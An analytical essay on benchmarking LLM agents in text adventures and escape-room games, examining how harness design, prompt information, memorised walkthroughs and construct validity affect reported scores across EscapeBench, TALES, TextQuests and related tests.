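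If there are proposals, the agent enters the "try action" state and tries them in turn until one works. Otherwise it stays in the "free explore" state and behaves like the basic agent. Failed attempts count as steps.

An invented run in the room with the rusty key shows how the modules interact.

| Action | Task list | Foresight | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| click(safe) | Adds "open the safe" | Runs, but the bag is empty | Free explore |
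| click(chest) | No change | Does not run | Free explore |
| click(key) | No change | Proposes apply(key, safe) | Try action |
| apply(key, safe) | Notes that the key failed | Does not run | Free explore |
| click(lubricant) | No change | Proposes craft(lubricant, key) | Try action |
| craft(lubricant, key) | No change | May not run | Free explore |
| apply(key, safe) | Deletes "open the safe" | Does not run | Free explore |

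The basic agent could forget the safe after ten steps, but EscapeAgent keeps it on a list. That list can also be misleading once the agent cleans the rusty key. The game file treats the clean key as the old key in a new state, so Foresight may not run. The model then has to realize that the listed failure happened when the key was still rusty.

### What the modules gained

| Model | Hints, basic agent | Hints, EscapeAgent | Reduction | Steps, basic agent | Steps, EscapeAgent |
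|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.3 | 5.0 | 51% | 724 | 453 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.5 | 7.9 | 45% | 982 | 645 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 16.5 | 9.7 | 41% | 1,103 | 747 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.2 | 10.6 | 30% | 1,002 | 752 |
| Ministral 8B | 25.3 | 19.5 | 23% | 1,557 | 1,234 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 19.8 | 23% | 1,543 | 1,272 |
| DeepSeek-LLM 67B | 25.5 | 20.1 | 21% | 1,558 | 1,285 |
| Phi-3 medium | 32.2 | 25.8 | 20% | 1,871 | 1,514 |
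| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.2 | 27.5 | 15% | 1,950 | 1,640 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 24.0 | 22.6 | 6% | 1,573 | 1,468 |

Llama 3.1 70B needed fewer hints with EscapeAgent than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed with the basic agent. A reader who didn't know the harnesses differed would rank the models in the wrong order.

Nine of the ten models saved a similar number of hints, between 4.6 and 6.8 per game. Qian and colleagues write that larger models benefited most, which is broadly true in percentage terms. The percentages differ mainly because the stronger models needed fewer hints to begin with.

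The fall in steps comes mostly from the fall in hints. GPT-4o took 271 fewer steps per game with EscapeAgent, and 264 of those were 50-step waits for the 5.3 hints it no longer needed. EscapeAgent takes fewer steps but uses more computation. The commercial models made about 800 calls per game in the basic agent and roughly 1.2 times as many in EscapeAgent, because running a module counts as a call but not as a step.

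### Creativity or memory?

Qian and colleagues' separate tests of the two modules, on the normal versions of the games, also included Llama 3.1 70B.

| Agent | GPT-4o: hints | GPT-4o: early exit progress | Llama 3.1 70B: hints | Llama 3.1 70B: early exit progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 9.8 | 20% | 14.7 | 17% |
| Reflection only | 6.8 | 37% | 11.3 | 29% |
| Foresight only | 7.2 | 49% | 11.0 | 22% |
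| Both | 5.0 | 45% | 7.2 | 28% |

Reflection, which is mainly a form of memory, produced 64% of the full reduction in hints by itself for GPT-4o. Foresight alone produced 55%, so the two benefits overlap. For Llama, the separate reductions add up to slightly less than the reduction from both modules together. With only 12 games, small differences in this table could be due to chance.

Neither module isolates one ability. Deciding that a safe is an unsolved task takes some judgement as well as memory. Foresight is supposed to supply the creativity, but it also makes the agent check its tools methodically, and its prompt reminds the model that it can craft. If a model did badly because it wasn't trying to craft, that reminder would improve its score without making it more inventive.

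Qian and colleagues also counted how many actions an agent tried on an item before one worked. The basic agent was more often right on its first attempt, although two of the smaller models, Phi-3 and Ministral, sometimes did better on the first attempt with EscapeAgent. EscapeAgent succeeded more often within ten attempts. This suggests that much of its advantage comes from trying more actions rather than choosing better ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because EscapeAgent may try an item earlier, before it has the right tool.

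The basic agent wasn't tested with its full history, so the closest evidence on memory alone comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that models play through text descriptions of a grid. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with this harness, and 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. The model also wrote about a sixth as much text, partly because it no longer had to work out the game again at every turn.

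OpenAI was testing its own model with its own software, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, later found a similar effect. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with one that preserved its reasoning, both at the highest reasoning setting. The setting also mattered less with the second harness, where scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard one.

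Memory also affects scores in text worlds. In *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026), removing an agent's record of what it had explored and achieved lowered its success rate in ALFWorld by 15.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of task and 17.9 on unfamiliar ones. The effect was smaller in TextCraft, where the agent has less to find. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) likewise finds memory most useful in games that need long-term planning.

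EscapeBench games are long and full of clues that matter later, so a ten-step memory is a severe handicap. I think forgetting explains a good part of the basic agent's poor results, though the chalk and pestle example shows that it can't explain every failure.

### Information in the prompt

A harness can also improve a score by supplying facts about the game. Cui and colleagues consider both privileged information, such as a list of working commands, and domain information, which the agent could discover by exploring. They tested Qwen3-8B on TextWorld with the kinds of information that four other projects put in their prompts.

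| Project | Information in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TALES | None | 18% |
| BALROG | Command patterns and rules of the world | 28% |
| IGE | Command patterns and rules of the world | 28% |
| AgentBoard | Command patterns | 32% |
| verl-agent | The commands valid at this moment | 39% |

Only the last prompt contains privileged information, and it more than doubled the score. The command patterns are domain information, and the agent could have obtained them by typing "help". Part of the gain from supplying them may therefore come from a small model not asking for help, or not using it well. Adding the rules of the world brought no further gain, but a difference of four points means little with ten games and one model.

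Cui and colleagues also argue that such information hides differences between models, because weak models can catch up with strong ones when a game becomes easy enough. An experiment on one model can't test this. By contrast, *lmgame-Bench* (2025) finds that adding perception and memory modules widens the differences between models. The gap also widened in EscapeBench, where Qwen2.5 7B needed about three times as many hints as GPT-4o in the basic agent and more than five times as many in EscapeAgent.

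The information also affects reinforcement learning, in which a model plays repeatedly and becomes more likely to make the choices that earned rewards. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the minimal prompt alone, with the text of "help" added, and with the valid commands added. They report that such information can inflate the success rate by up to 60%.

The list of valid commands helped greatly in ALFWorld and TextWorldExpress, but brought no similar improvement in TextWorld and lowered success in ScienceWorld. Cui and colleagues point out that a valid command can still put the agent in a dead state, and that the list becomes very long in ScienceWorld. TextWorldExpress also has dead states, so they may not fully explain the difference. The "help" text improved results in every game except TextWorldExpress, where it only repeats the goal.

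Cui and colleagues conclude that agents trained with the list come to rely on it and fail to generalize. Removing the list after training would test this directly. In TextWorldExpress, their agents showed little or no learning, so having the list during play probably accounted for much of the benefit there.

### When the action format breaks the agent

The largest effect in the TALES experiments came from removing the function for submitting commands. Without it, Claude Opus 4.8 often wrote imaginary game replies, and its average score on matched Jericho games fell from 38.9% to 5.3%. The matched games must have been easier than most, since the model averages 17.3% on all 54 Jericho games with the function.

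A harness could also solve this problem by keeping the first command and deleting the rest. Cui and colleagues chose not to, because they want to avoid fixes tailored to particular models. They regard the function as a standard interface, and it adds only one sentence to the prompt. But just five of the ten best configurations in TALES use it, so the harness is not exactly the same for all of them.

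Their control run suggests that this matters little. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 17.8% in Jericho with the function and 16.2% without it, with standard deviations across runs of 1.8 and 1.2 points. That model could already play by typing commands, though, so the result may not apply to models that have trouble with either format. The 5.3% is a good example of the warning in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) that an agent's failure may come from a broken harness rather than a lack of ability.

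### Does the harness matter more than the model?

The contribution of the software around the model, or harness, depends on which models and harnesses researchers compare. In EscapeBench, the harness mattered more than the choice between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. EscapeAgent needed 5.9 fewer hints than the basic agent, averaged over the two models, while GPT-4o needed 3.6 fewer than Llama, averaged over the two agents. If Qwen2.5 7B replaces Llama, the difference between harnesses falls to 5.0 hints and the difference between models grows to 22.2.

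Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often matters more than the model when models of similar strength do long tasks. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, twice each.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
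| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

A different model leads in each column. Zhang and colleagues calculated the variance of each model's scores across the harnesses, and the variance of the scores within each harness across the models. On average, the variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models. But they chose the three models for their similar scores on a public leaderboard, which keeps the variance across models small. Many of the gaps between models are also only a few points, so chance could have produced some of the changes in rank.

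Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three commercial or open-source programming harnesses. To check for chance, they also reran the same model in the same harness. On the hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning with the same harness. No harness was consistently best.

They did find large effects for particular pairs of model and harness. The OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the others with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not continue responses that had reached the length limit. With another model, it scored 14 points above one rival. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 pairs, also finds that the best harness depends on the model and the task.

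*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds that, across many benchmarks, the range of model effects is 5.2 times as wide as the range of harness effects. This fits the EscapeBench comparison with Qwen2.5 7B, since a wide range of models leaves more room for their scores to differ.

These results are compatible if the harness matters most when it leaves out something the model needs. The programming harnesses that Liu and Han compared all let a model read files, run commands and see its earlier work. In the basic EscapeBench agent, the model can't see most of its earlier work, so restoring some of it has a large effect.

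### Minimal or rich?

Cui and colleagues defend a minimal harness because it gives every model the same starting point. If an agent with elaborate memory and planning software solves a Jericho game, researchers can subtract the score achieved with the minimal harness to see what the software added. ARC Prize also wants a comparison that does not depend on each company's features, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve its games with the standard harness.

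OpenAI favours tests that match real use. Its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its products preserve that reasoning, so a harness that deletes it tests the model under conditions that users don't face. Minimal harnesses also involve choices that suit some models better than others, as Claude's imaginary replies show.

The Decoder reports that ARC Prize responded to OpenAI by defending its standard set-up as the fairer comparison. In September 2026, ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of score, clearly labelled. I think this is the best solution, because a buyer choosing an agent and a researcher comparing models need different numbers. But a minimal harness should add as little as possible while keeping what the model has already seen and thought, so the basic EscapeBench agent is too restricted to count as minimal.

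### What makes two scores comparable?

Zhang and colleagues propose that every published score come with a "Harness Card" describing the software, including its memory, functions, retries, checks and limits. For a text-based puzzle environment, the description should cover at least these points:

- the exact model and its reasoning setting
- the full text of every prompt, including those for added modules
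- how many past steps the model sees, and whether the record includes scene descriptions and its own reasoning
- any other model that helps, such as OpenAI's o3, which writes the reflections in lmgame-Bench's memory module
- any facts about valid commands or the rules of the world that the game itself has not revealed
- the action format, and what the harness does with a response that does not fit it
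- the step budget, the rule for hints, and whether failed proposals and calls to modules count as steps
- the number of runs and how much their scores vary

Disclosure lets readers see that two harnesses differ, but not what the models would have scored in the same one. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept two ways of comparing models. Researchers can run all the models in one harness, which ranks them for that harness only, or run each model in at least two harnesses and report how the ranking changes. Liu and Han would also rerun each combination of model and harness. Qian and colleagues tested ten models with both of their agents, but published only basic-agent results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It needed the fewest hints with that agent, but it is unknown whether it would also have needed the fewest with EscapeAgent.

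## Is the agent solving the game or remembering it?

In well-known games, the strongest models both solve the game and remember it. They know parts of published solutions from training, but in most long games they still score far less than someone following the solution would. Leaving hints out of the prompt doesn't remove this knowledge, because it is in the model's parameters.

### How a solution gets into a model

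Language models learn from text that includes much of the public web, where players have posted solutions to *Zork* and similar games for decades. A model that trains on many copies of a walkthrough may be able to reproduce parts of it. Researchers use the term contamination for test answers that appear in training data.

Researchers also publish solutions. Jericho's software includes walkthroughs, and Cui and colleagues have released tens of thousands of logs of agents playing. Although they publish only the agents' commands and scores for games with restrictive licences, a high-scoring list of commands is almost a walkthrough.

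A model's reasoning sometimes shows that it knew about a game before playing it. In one run of *Zork I*, the player's sword glowed blue, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that a grue might be nearby. Grues are monsters in *Zork*, but the game had not yet mentioned them. The model must have known about them beforehand, though this doesn't show that it knew how to solve the game.

Another approach is to quiz the model without letting it play. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) maps locations in 11 Jericho games from their walkthroughs, then asks GPT-4.1 mini for routes between those locations. The model got fewer than 20% right in every game and fewer than 10% in eight of them. This suggests little contamination, but only for one small model. The quiz could also miss a model that can recite the opening commands of a game but can't give a route between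 two places in the middle.

*Playing With AI* (2026), a study of four chat models playing *Zork I*, has weaker safeguards. It describes its set-up as a test of "genuine problem-solving rather than memorization" and notes that the models had no special training on *Zork*. But ordinary training text can contain the solution, the prompt includes the game's name, and the models could consult their previous chats. The TALES prompt omits the game's name, although a model can easily recognize *Zork* from the white house and the mailbox.

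### Why following a solution takes skill

A walkthrough works only while the game is in the state its writer expected. Suppose an agent remembers the 11-step solution to the room with the rusty key, but forgets to pick up the lubricant at step 3. It then can't clean the key, so it can't open the safe, get the card or use the lock. If it recites the remaining eight actions anyway, six will fail. To recover, it has to notice the first failure, work out the cause, fetch the lubricant and resume at the right step.

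Chance can cause the same trouble. In *Zork I*, a fight may last longer than it did for the guide's writer, or a thief may steal something the player needs later.

*FlashAdventure* reports that GPT-4o showed contamination and made-up answers on 3 of 10 questions about specific situations in the browser games. In one case, GPT-4o correctly described part of a game but failed to carry out the corresponding action when it played. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of prior knowledge of the games, yet played better.

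### The 500-step Jericho runs

In the late-2026 revision of TALES, Cui and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 up to 500 steps in each of the 54 Jericho games, with five runs per game. Both models used maximum reasoning effort and could see the whole history. Cui and colleagues blocked the save, restore and undo commands, so an agent could not take back a fatal mistake.

| Player | Score at 100 steps | Score at 500 steps |
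|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0% | 57.0% |
| Walkthroughs | 58.2% | 95.8% |

On the first step of *Zork I*, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary included the sentence "I know the classic walkthrough". The model's average score was 85.7%, and Claude Opus 5.5 earned every point in all five runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which knew about the game's grues, had scored at most 17% in 1,000 steps.

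Cui and colleagues think GPT-6 Astra improves on earlier models mainly in recovering from setbacks rather than in remembering solutions. They say earlier models began a remembered solution but got stuck in a loop after a setback such as a death or a restart, while GPT-6 Astra finds its place again and finishes the solution.

That explanation fits the results in *Zork I*, but the published numbers don't test it directly. The new models made only modestly fewer errors than earlier ones. In the first 100 steps, GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.1 repeated failures and references to absent objects per Jericho game, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 8.2, compared with 7.7 to 11.6 for the ten leading earlier configurations. The new models may also remember longer stretches of the walkthroughs. Putting a complete walkthrough in an older model's prompt would help separate the two explanations, because a model that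 still got lost after the first surprise would be failing to recover, not failing to remember.

GPT-6 Astra never reached the maximum score in 29 of the 54 games. Walkthroughs reach it within 500 steps in 21 of those 29. These 21 games account for 76% of the model's shortfall against the walkthroughs, so the step limit can't explain most of it.

If agents scored mainly by remembering games, they should score highest on the most famous ones. Infocom was the leading publisher of text adventures in the 1980s, and Jericho and TextQuests share 17 of its games. The next table shows averages of Cui and colleagues' per-game scores at 500 steps. A game counts as short if its walkthrough earns all the points within 100 steps.

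| Games | Number | Walkthroughs | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short games | 20 | 100% | 98% | 81% |
| Longer Infocom games | 17 | 99% | 51% | 41% |
| Other longer games | 17 | 88% | 46% | 44% |

A game's length affects scores much more than its publisher does. The comparison is rough, because some of the other longer games are famous too, including *Colossal Cave Adventure*, in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99.6%. Still, well-known solutions do not guarantee a high score.

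GPT-6 Astra averages 29 to 33 points behind the walkthroughs at every budget from 100 to 500 steps. By step 500, the gap has almost disappeared in the short games but has grown in the longer ones. Walkthroughs average only 34% in the longer games at step 100, so the gap there was at most 34 points, and by step 500 it is 45. An agent repeating complete solutions from memory would not fall further behind like this.

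A large step budget can make little difference, as in two of the Infocom games. GPT-6 Astra averaged 10.0% in *Sorcerer* and 11.7% in *Spellbreaker*, although both can be completed within 500 steps by following a walkthrough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also scored 11.7% in *Spellbreaker*, with a fifth of the steps.

Missing information may partly explain the low scores. Many Infocom games came with printed items containing information that players needed for some puzzles. TextQuests puts that text in the prompt, while TALES gives the agent only what the game displays. An agent that remembered the full solution would not need the printed items, so the low scores suggest that the models only partly remember some famous games.

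### TextQuests with and without clues

TextQuests, by Phan and colleagues, consists of 25 Infocom games, which can take people more than 30 hours each and require hundreds of exact commands. It counts checkpoints instead of the games' own points, which often reward exploration or replaying. *The Witness*, for example, has as many as 30 endings. For each game g, Phan and colleagues calculate the largest share of checkpoints that the agent has completed at any one time, P_g, and average it over the N games:

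average progress = (1/N) × Σ P_g.

Suppose a game has 20 checkpoints. An agent reaches 8, goes back to a point where it had 5, and finishes with 7. Its progress is still 8/20, or 40%, so going back doesn't reduce it.

Every model plays once without clues and once with InvisiClues, the official hint booklets, which give hints in stages rather than full solutions. For a control panel in *Zork I*, the first hint is that the player can turn a bolt, the second that this takes a wrench, and the third that the panel must be active. The agent still has to find the wrench and work out how to activate the panel.

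| Model | Progress without clues | Progress with clues | Games completed with clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 42.1% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3% | 13.4% | 0 |

No model completed any game without clues. Extending the runs from 500 to 800 steps raised GPT-5's progress only to 41.2% without clues and 74.7% with them. These results are from 2025, and current models would probably do much better, given the recent gains in Jericho. Phan and colleagues keep a leaderboard on the project's website.

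Comparing runs with and without the clue booklets helps separate not knowing what to do from being unable to do it. GPT-5 made 37.8% progress without the booklets and 70% with them, so it evidently did not know much of what they contained, or could not recall it when needed. It did not complete the remaining 30% even with the clues, so it must also have had trouble interpreting or following them.

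Some of that trouble came from failing to keep track of the game. In *Wishbringer*, most models couldn't get back down a cliff they had climbed, although they only had to reverse the directions still in their record. In *Zork I*, models misremembered the room where they had dropped a matchbook. Such mistakes would spoil a memorized solution as easily as an original plan.

A model that makes more progress without clues doesn't always make more with them. Grok 3 mini was ahead of GPT-5 mini without clues but behind it with them. Claude Haiku 3.5 gained almost nothing from the clue booklets. A small gain like this can mean that a model couldn't use the clues or, if its score was already high without them, that it may have known the solutions.

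The comparison can't show whether GPT-5 discovered the steps behind its unaided 37.8% progress, remembered them, or did some of each. The prompt names the game, which makes recall easier.

TextQuests also makes recovery easier than the long TALES runs do, because the agent can return to any earlier step. This option improved progress by more than 10 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and by 6 points for Grok 3 mini. An agent that has lost its place in a remembered solution can go back to the last step where the game matched that solution.

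### Could agents remember EscapeBench?

EscapeBench has the same weakness as Jericho, because the original online games have official guides and the benchmark's own solutions are public. The text versions use different wording and commands, but a model that remembers rubbing soap on a zipper could easily turn that into apply(soap, handbag).

The 2024 models don't seem to have relied much on memory. They needed more hints when the descriptions revealed less, whereas wording should matter little to an agent that already knows the answer. They also needed many hints on steps that required typing a code, which would be among the easiest for an agent that had memorized the solution.

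Newer models are more likely to have been trained on the transcribed games and their solutions. El Filali and Bedar write that a leaderboard score is valid only while the benchmark remains uncontaminated, so a high EscapeBench score from a 2026 model would need further checks.

One check is whether the agent uses information it could not have found yet. In the room with the rusty key, the code 1672 is on the portrait. A random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, so an agent that enters the code on its first try without having clicked the portrait almost certainly remembered it. This check doesn't work for the soap, because an agent that knows what soap does to a zipper would choose the same action as one that remembers the guide.

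### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished games | Prevents recall of the solution | Lasts only until someone publishes the game or its logs |
| Generated puzzles | Provides new solutions for every test | Models can learn the generator's patterns |
| Altered versions of known games | Shows whether an agent relies on the old solution | The change may also make the game easier or harder |

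Unpublished games keep what makes human-written puzzles interesting, including unusual uses of objects. Cui and colleagues recommend adding newly written games to future tests. They also describe a puzzle from *Break-In*, which has less documentation than the games in Jericho. At step 177, GPT-6 Astra connected a red hat with a cockerel guarding a chicken coop, because a rooster has a red comb. It put on the hat at step 217, and at step 231 the cockerel looked at the model's head and let it into the coop. They argue that recalling a walkthrough cannot produce this kind of reasoning. The example is good, but it covers only one puzzle in one run, and the model may have seen the documentation that does exist.

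Such games don't stay unfamiliar to models for long. *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* reports the first success on a ten-room dungeon that its designer wrote from scratch in April 2026 as a private test. The post also describes the three keys, the rotating room and where to find the handle that turns it, so a model trained on the post will know part of the solution. Cui and colleagues likewise warn that an obscure game can enter the next training set once its transcripts are public.

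The strongest models can also do well in unfamiliar environments, such as the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, worked out the games' mechanics and wrote them down as logical rules. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, though scores on this test depend heavily on the harness. Because the games are abstract, they don't test whether an agent would think of using soap on a zipper, but they do show that an agent can play well without a remembered walkthrough.

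Newly generated puzzles, such as those in AgentEscapeBench, have no old answers for a model to remember, but the model may still become familiar with the generator's templates. Cui and colleagues suggest having one model write games, a person check them and another model play them, which could produce more varied puzzles.

*AgentOdyssey* generates its games and quizzes agents about the game world before and after they play. GPT-5 in the basic agent answered 32% of the questions correctly beforehand and 49% afterwards. The first score reflects guessing and general knowledge, and the 17-point gain reflects what the agent learned. With a published game, a high score before play would suggest contamination.

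Altered games can measure how much a score depends on memory, which a quiz can't do. In the room with the rusty key, designers could change the code from 1672 to 4825 and leave everything else alone. An agent that reads the portrait would be unaffected, while one that recites the old solution would type the wrong number. Designers could also make the key frozen instead of rusty, so the agent has to warm it rather than oil it. This tests whether the agent notices a change in the puzzle's logic, but the new version may be harder for everyone.

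A group of people who have never played the game can correct for that. If A is the agent's score and P is the people's score, then

memory effect = (A_original − A_altered) − (P_original − P_altered).

Suppose the agent falls from 80% on the original game to 50% on the altered one, and people fall from 60% to 55%. The alteration probably made the game about 5 points harder, and the other 25 points of the agent's drop come from its reliance on memory of the original. Each person should play only one version, since they could remember the solution too.

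The 25 points would still overstate how much memory helped in the original game, because memory can hurt the agent in the altered one. The agent may waste steps on the old code or conclude that the lock is broken. It would be less likely to recognize a third version with the same underlying puzzles but new names, a new story and a new code, so its score there would be a better estimate of what it can do without remembering.

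## What does a high score say about general ability?

A high score directly shows only that one model, in one harness, completed much of one set of games. Researchers often conclude more. Guo and colleagues, for example, call the abilities that AgentEscapeBench measures "directly transferable to real-world agentic deployments", but they do not report testing any agent outside the escape rooms.

### Four claims of increasing strength

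| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model completes these games | Repeated runs, a full description of the harness and a margin of error |
| It explores and uses tools well in text worlds | Similar results in other text worlds, including unpublished ones |
| It will do the same in other settings | Scores that predict performance on software, web or household tasks |
| It is a generally capable agent | Results from many very different settings, and a definition of general capability to test against |

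Every claim after the first depends on construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that a capability, unlike a person's height, can't be measured directly. Researchers have to infer it from several imperfect tests. They look for six kinds of evidence.

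| Kind of validity | What it requires | Example from escape rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The test looks like a plausible measure | Freeing a zipper with soap looks like creative tool use |
| Content | The test covers all the important parts of the ability | The rooms include crafting but no other people |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same ability | EscapeBench and TALES rank models in a similar order |
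| Discriminant | Scores agree less with tests of other abilities | A trivia quiz ranks the same models differently |
| Predictive | Scores predict later performance | Good escapers also turn out to be good at fixing software |
| Ecological | The test resembles real conditions | A real room has no list of its relevant objects |

Tests of agents have extra problems because a program has to set up a world and judge what happened in it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) provides a checklist with two main requirements. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability being tested (task validity), and the scoring should correctly detect success (outcome validity). The paper applies the checklist to ten widely used tests and reports flaws that could distort scores by up to 100% in relative terms, as when a true success rate of 20%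 appears as 40%.

Text-based puzzles have strong outcome validity because the program keeps a full record of its world. Their task validity is weaker, because an agent can fail with a sensible idea that the designers didn't foresee, or succeed by trying every combination. Tests based on real work have validity problems too. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) lists software task descriptions that don't match the corresponding code changes, weak checks of the agent's solution, and contamination.

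### Do different tests rank models alike?

Nine of the twelve models tested in EscapeBench also have scores in TALES, and the models that needed fewer hints in EscapeBench mostly scored higher in TALES, with a rank correlation of 0.92. With only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.98, but this is still good evidence of convergent validity.

The nine models range from small ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters to the best commercial models of 2024, and the stronger models would probably lead on most tests, so the agreement is not evidence of discriminant validity. The agreement is looser among newer models, as the five that appear in both TALES and AgentEscapeBench show.

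| Model | TALES, all tasks | Jericho games only | AgentEscapeBench, 15 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 16.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 17.8% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | 57.5% | 17.2% | 40.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34.3% | 4.0% | 10.0% |

GPT-5 did about as well as GPT-5.4 in the Jericho games but solved far fewer of the 15-node puzzles in AgentEscapeBench. Guo and colleagues found that even in the smallest puzzles, GPT-5 left out a required input about three times per task, while the other models rarely did. This suggests that its low score reflects trouble with function calls as well as with puzzles. It also supports Cui and colleagues' decision to use plain commands, which they made because a rigid format makes failures hard to interpret.

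Cui and colleagues also argue that performance in text games is likely to be linked to performance in other work, because an agent anywhere has to learn the rules of its surroundings, track their current state and choose useful actions. An agent editing software can try to read a file it has just deleted, much as a player can reach for an object that is no longer there. The analogy is convincing, but it only establishes face validity. All the correlations they report are between measurements taken within TALES.

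Nobody appears to have published a correlation between scores on EscapeBench, AgentEscapeBench, TextQuests or TALES and scores on software or web tasks. The nearest evidence comes from *lmgame-Bench*, which compares eight models on six video games and 20 other tests. Scores in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, correlated with scores in mathematics and coding, while scores in the courtroom game *Ace Attorney*, which has the most text, correlated with scores on a language test.

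Eight models are too few to establish such links. If the true correlation were zero, a sample of eight could still produce a correlation of 0.7 about one time in twenty. *lmgame-Bench* also predicts how models rank in each game from five categories of ability, and for Sokoban its predictions correlate at 0.93 with the real results. But the formula fits six adjustable numbers (a weight for each category and a constant) to only eight models, so a close match is easy to get.

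A language model's score on one test may not predict its score on another. *APTBench* (2025) compared scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and short coding problems with scores on software, command-line and customer-service tasks for agents. Most correlations were weak and negative.

A better study would test many models on text games, on web or software tasks, and on a general test such as a knowledge quiz. It could then calculate how far text games and web tasks agree once the general test is taken into account:

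r(T,W | G) = [r(T,W) − r(T,G) × r(W,G)] ÷ √[(1 − r(T,G)²)(1 − r(W,G)²)],

where r is a correlation, T is the text-game score, W the web score and G the general score. Suppose T and W have a correlation of 0.80. If each has a correlation of 0.85 with G, the result is only 0.28, so the games add little to what the quiz already predicts. If each has a correlation of 0.60 with G, the result is 0.69, and the games evidently measure something the quiz misses.

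### Does training on games help elsewhere?

Another approach is to train an agent on a game and test it in another setting. If its performance there improves, the two must share some skill. *lmgame-Bench* reports training Qwen2.5-7B on simplified versions of either Sokoban or Tetris. The table gives the model's scores before and after training.

| Test | Before | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
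| Larger Sokoban board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Stacking blocks on a grid | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop, a simulated online shop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| School mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

The improvement in WebShop is the most relevant result, because shopping has little in common with pushing boxes. Some of it may come from learning the prompt format, which was the same in training and testing, rather than from better decisions. The database score fell, so training on a game can also worsen performance on other tasks.

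Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, included two text worlds in a similar experiment. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in one of four environments at a time and tested it in the other three, repeating each experiment three times. In early trials, scores in the unfamiliar environments fell as the score in the training environment rose. The researchers therefore looked for training environments that reduce scores elsewhere the least.

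| Training environment | Amount of information in each observation | Difficulty of planning | Performance in the other environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | Medium | High | High |
| Sokoban | High | High | High |
| WebShop | High | Low | Medium |
| ALFWorld | Low | Medium | Low |

The two text worlds are at opposite ends of the last column. Training in Sokoban prepared the model better for ScienceWorld than training in ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld, like ScienceWorld, consists of rooms and everyday objects. Liu and colleagues conclude that rich observations and difficult planning matter more than realism. Four environments are too few to establish this, but a further experiment supports the point about observations. Adding irrelevant details to the observations during training consistently improved performance in other environments.

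In some of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model had already trained on data from the test environments. It could not learn ScienceWorld by trial and error, so they first trained it on expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld and its own runs from ALFWorld and WebShop. These experiments show how well an agent keeps one skill while practising another, but they are weaker evidence of whether it can handle an environment it has never seen.

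The early trials also affect how to interpret a high score. Suppose two agents both complete 90% of ALFWorld's chores, but only one trained there. The other agent's score is better evidence of how it would do in an unfamiliar setting.

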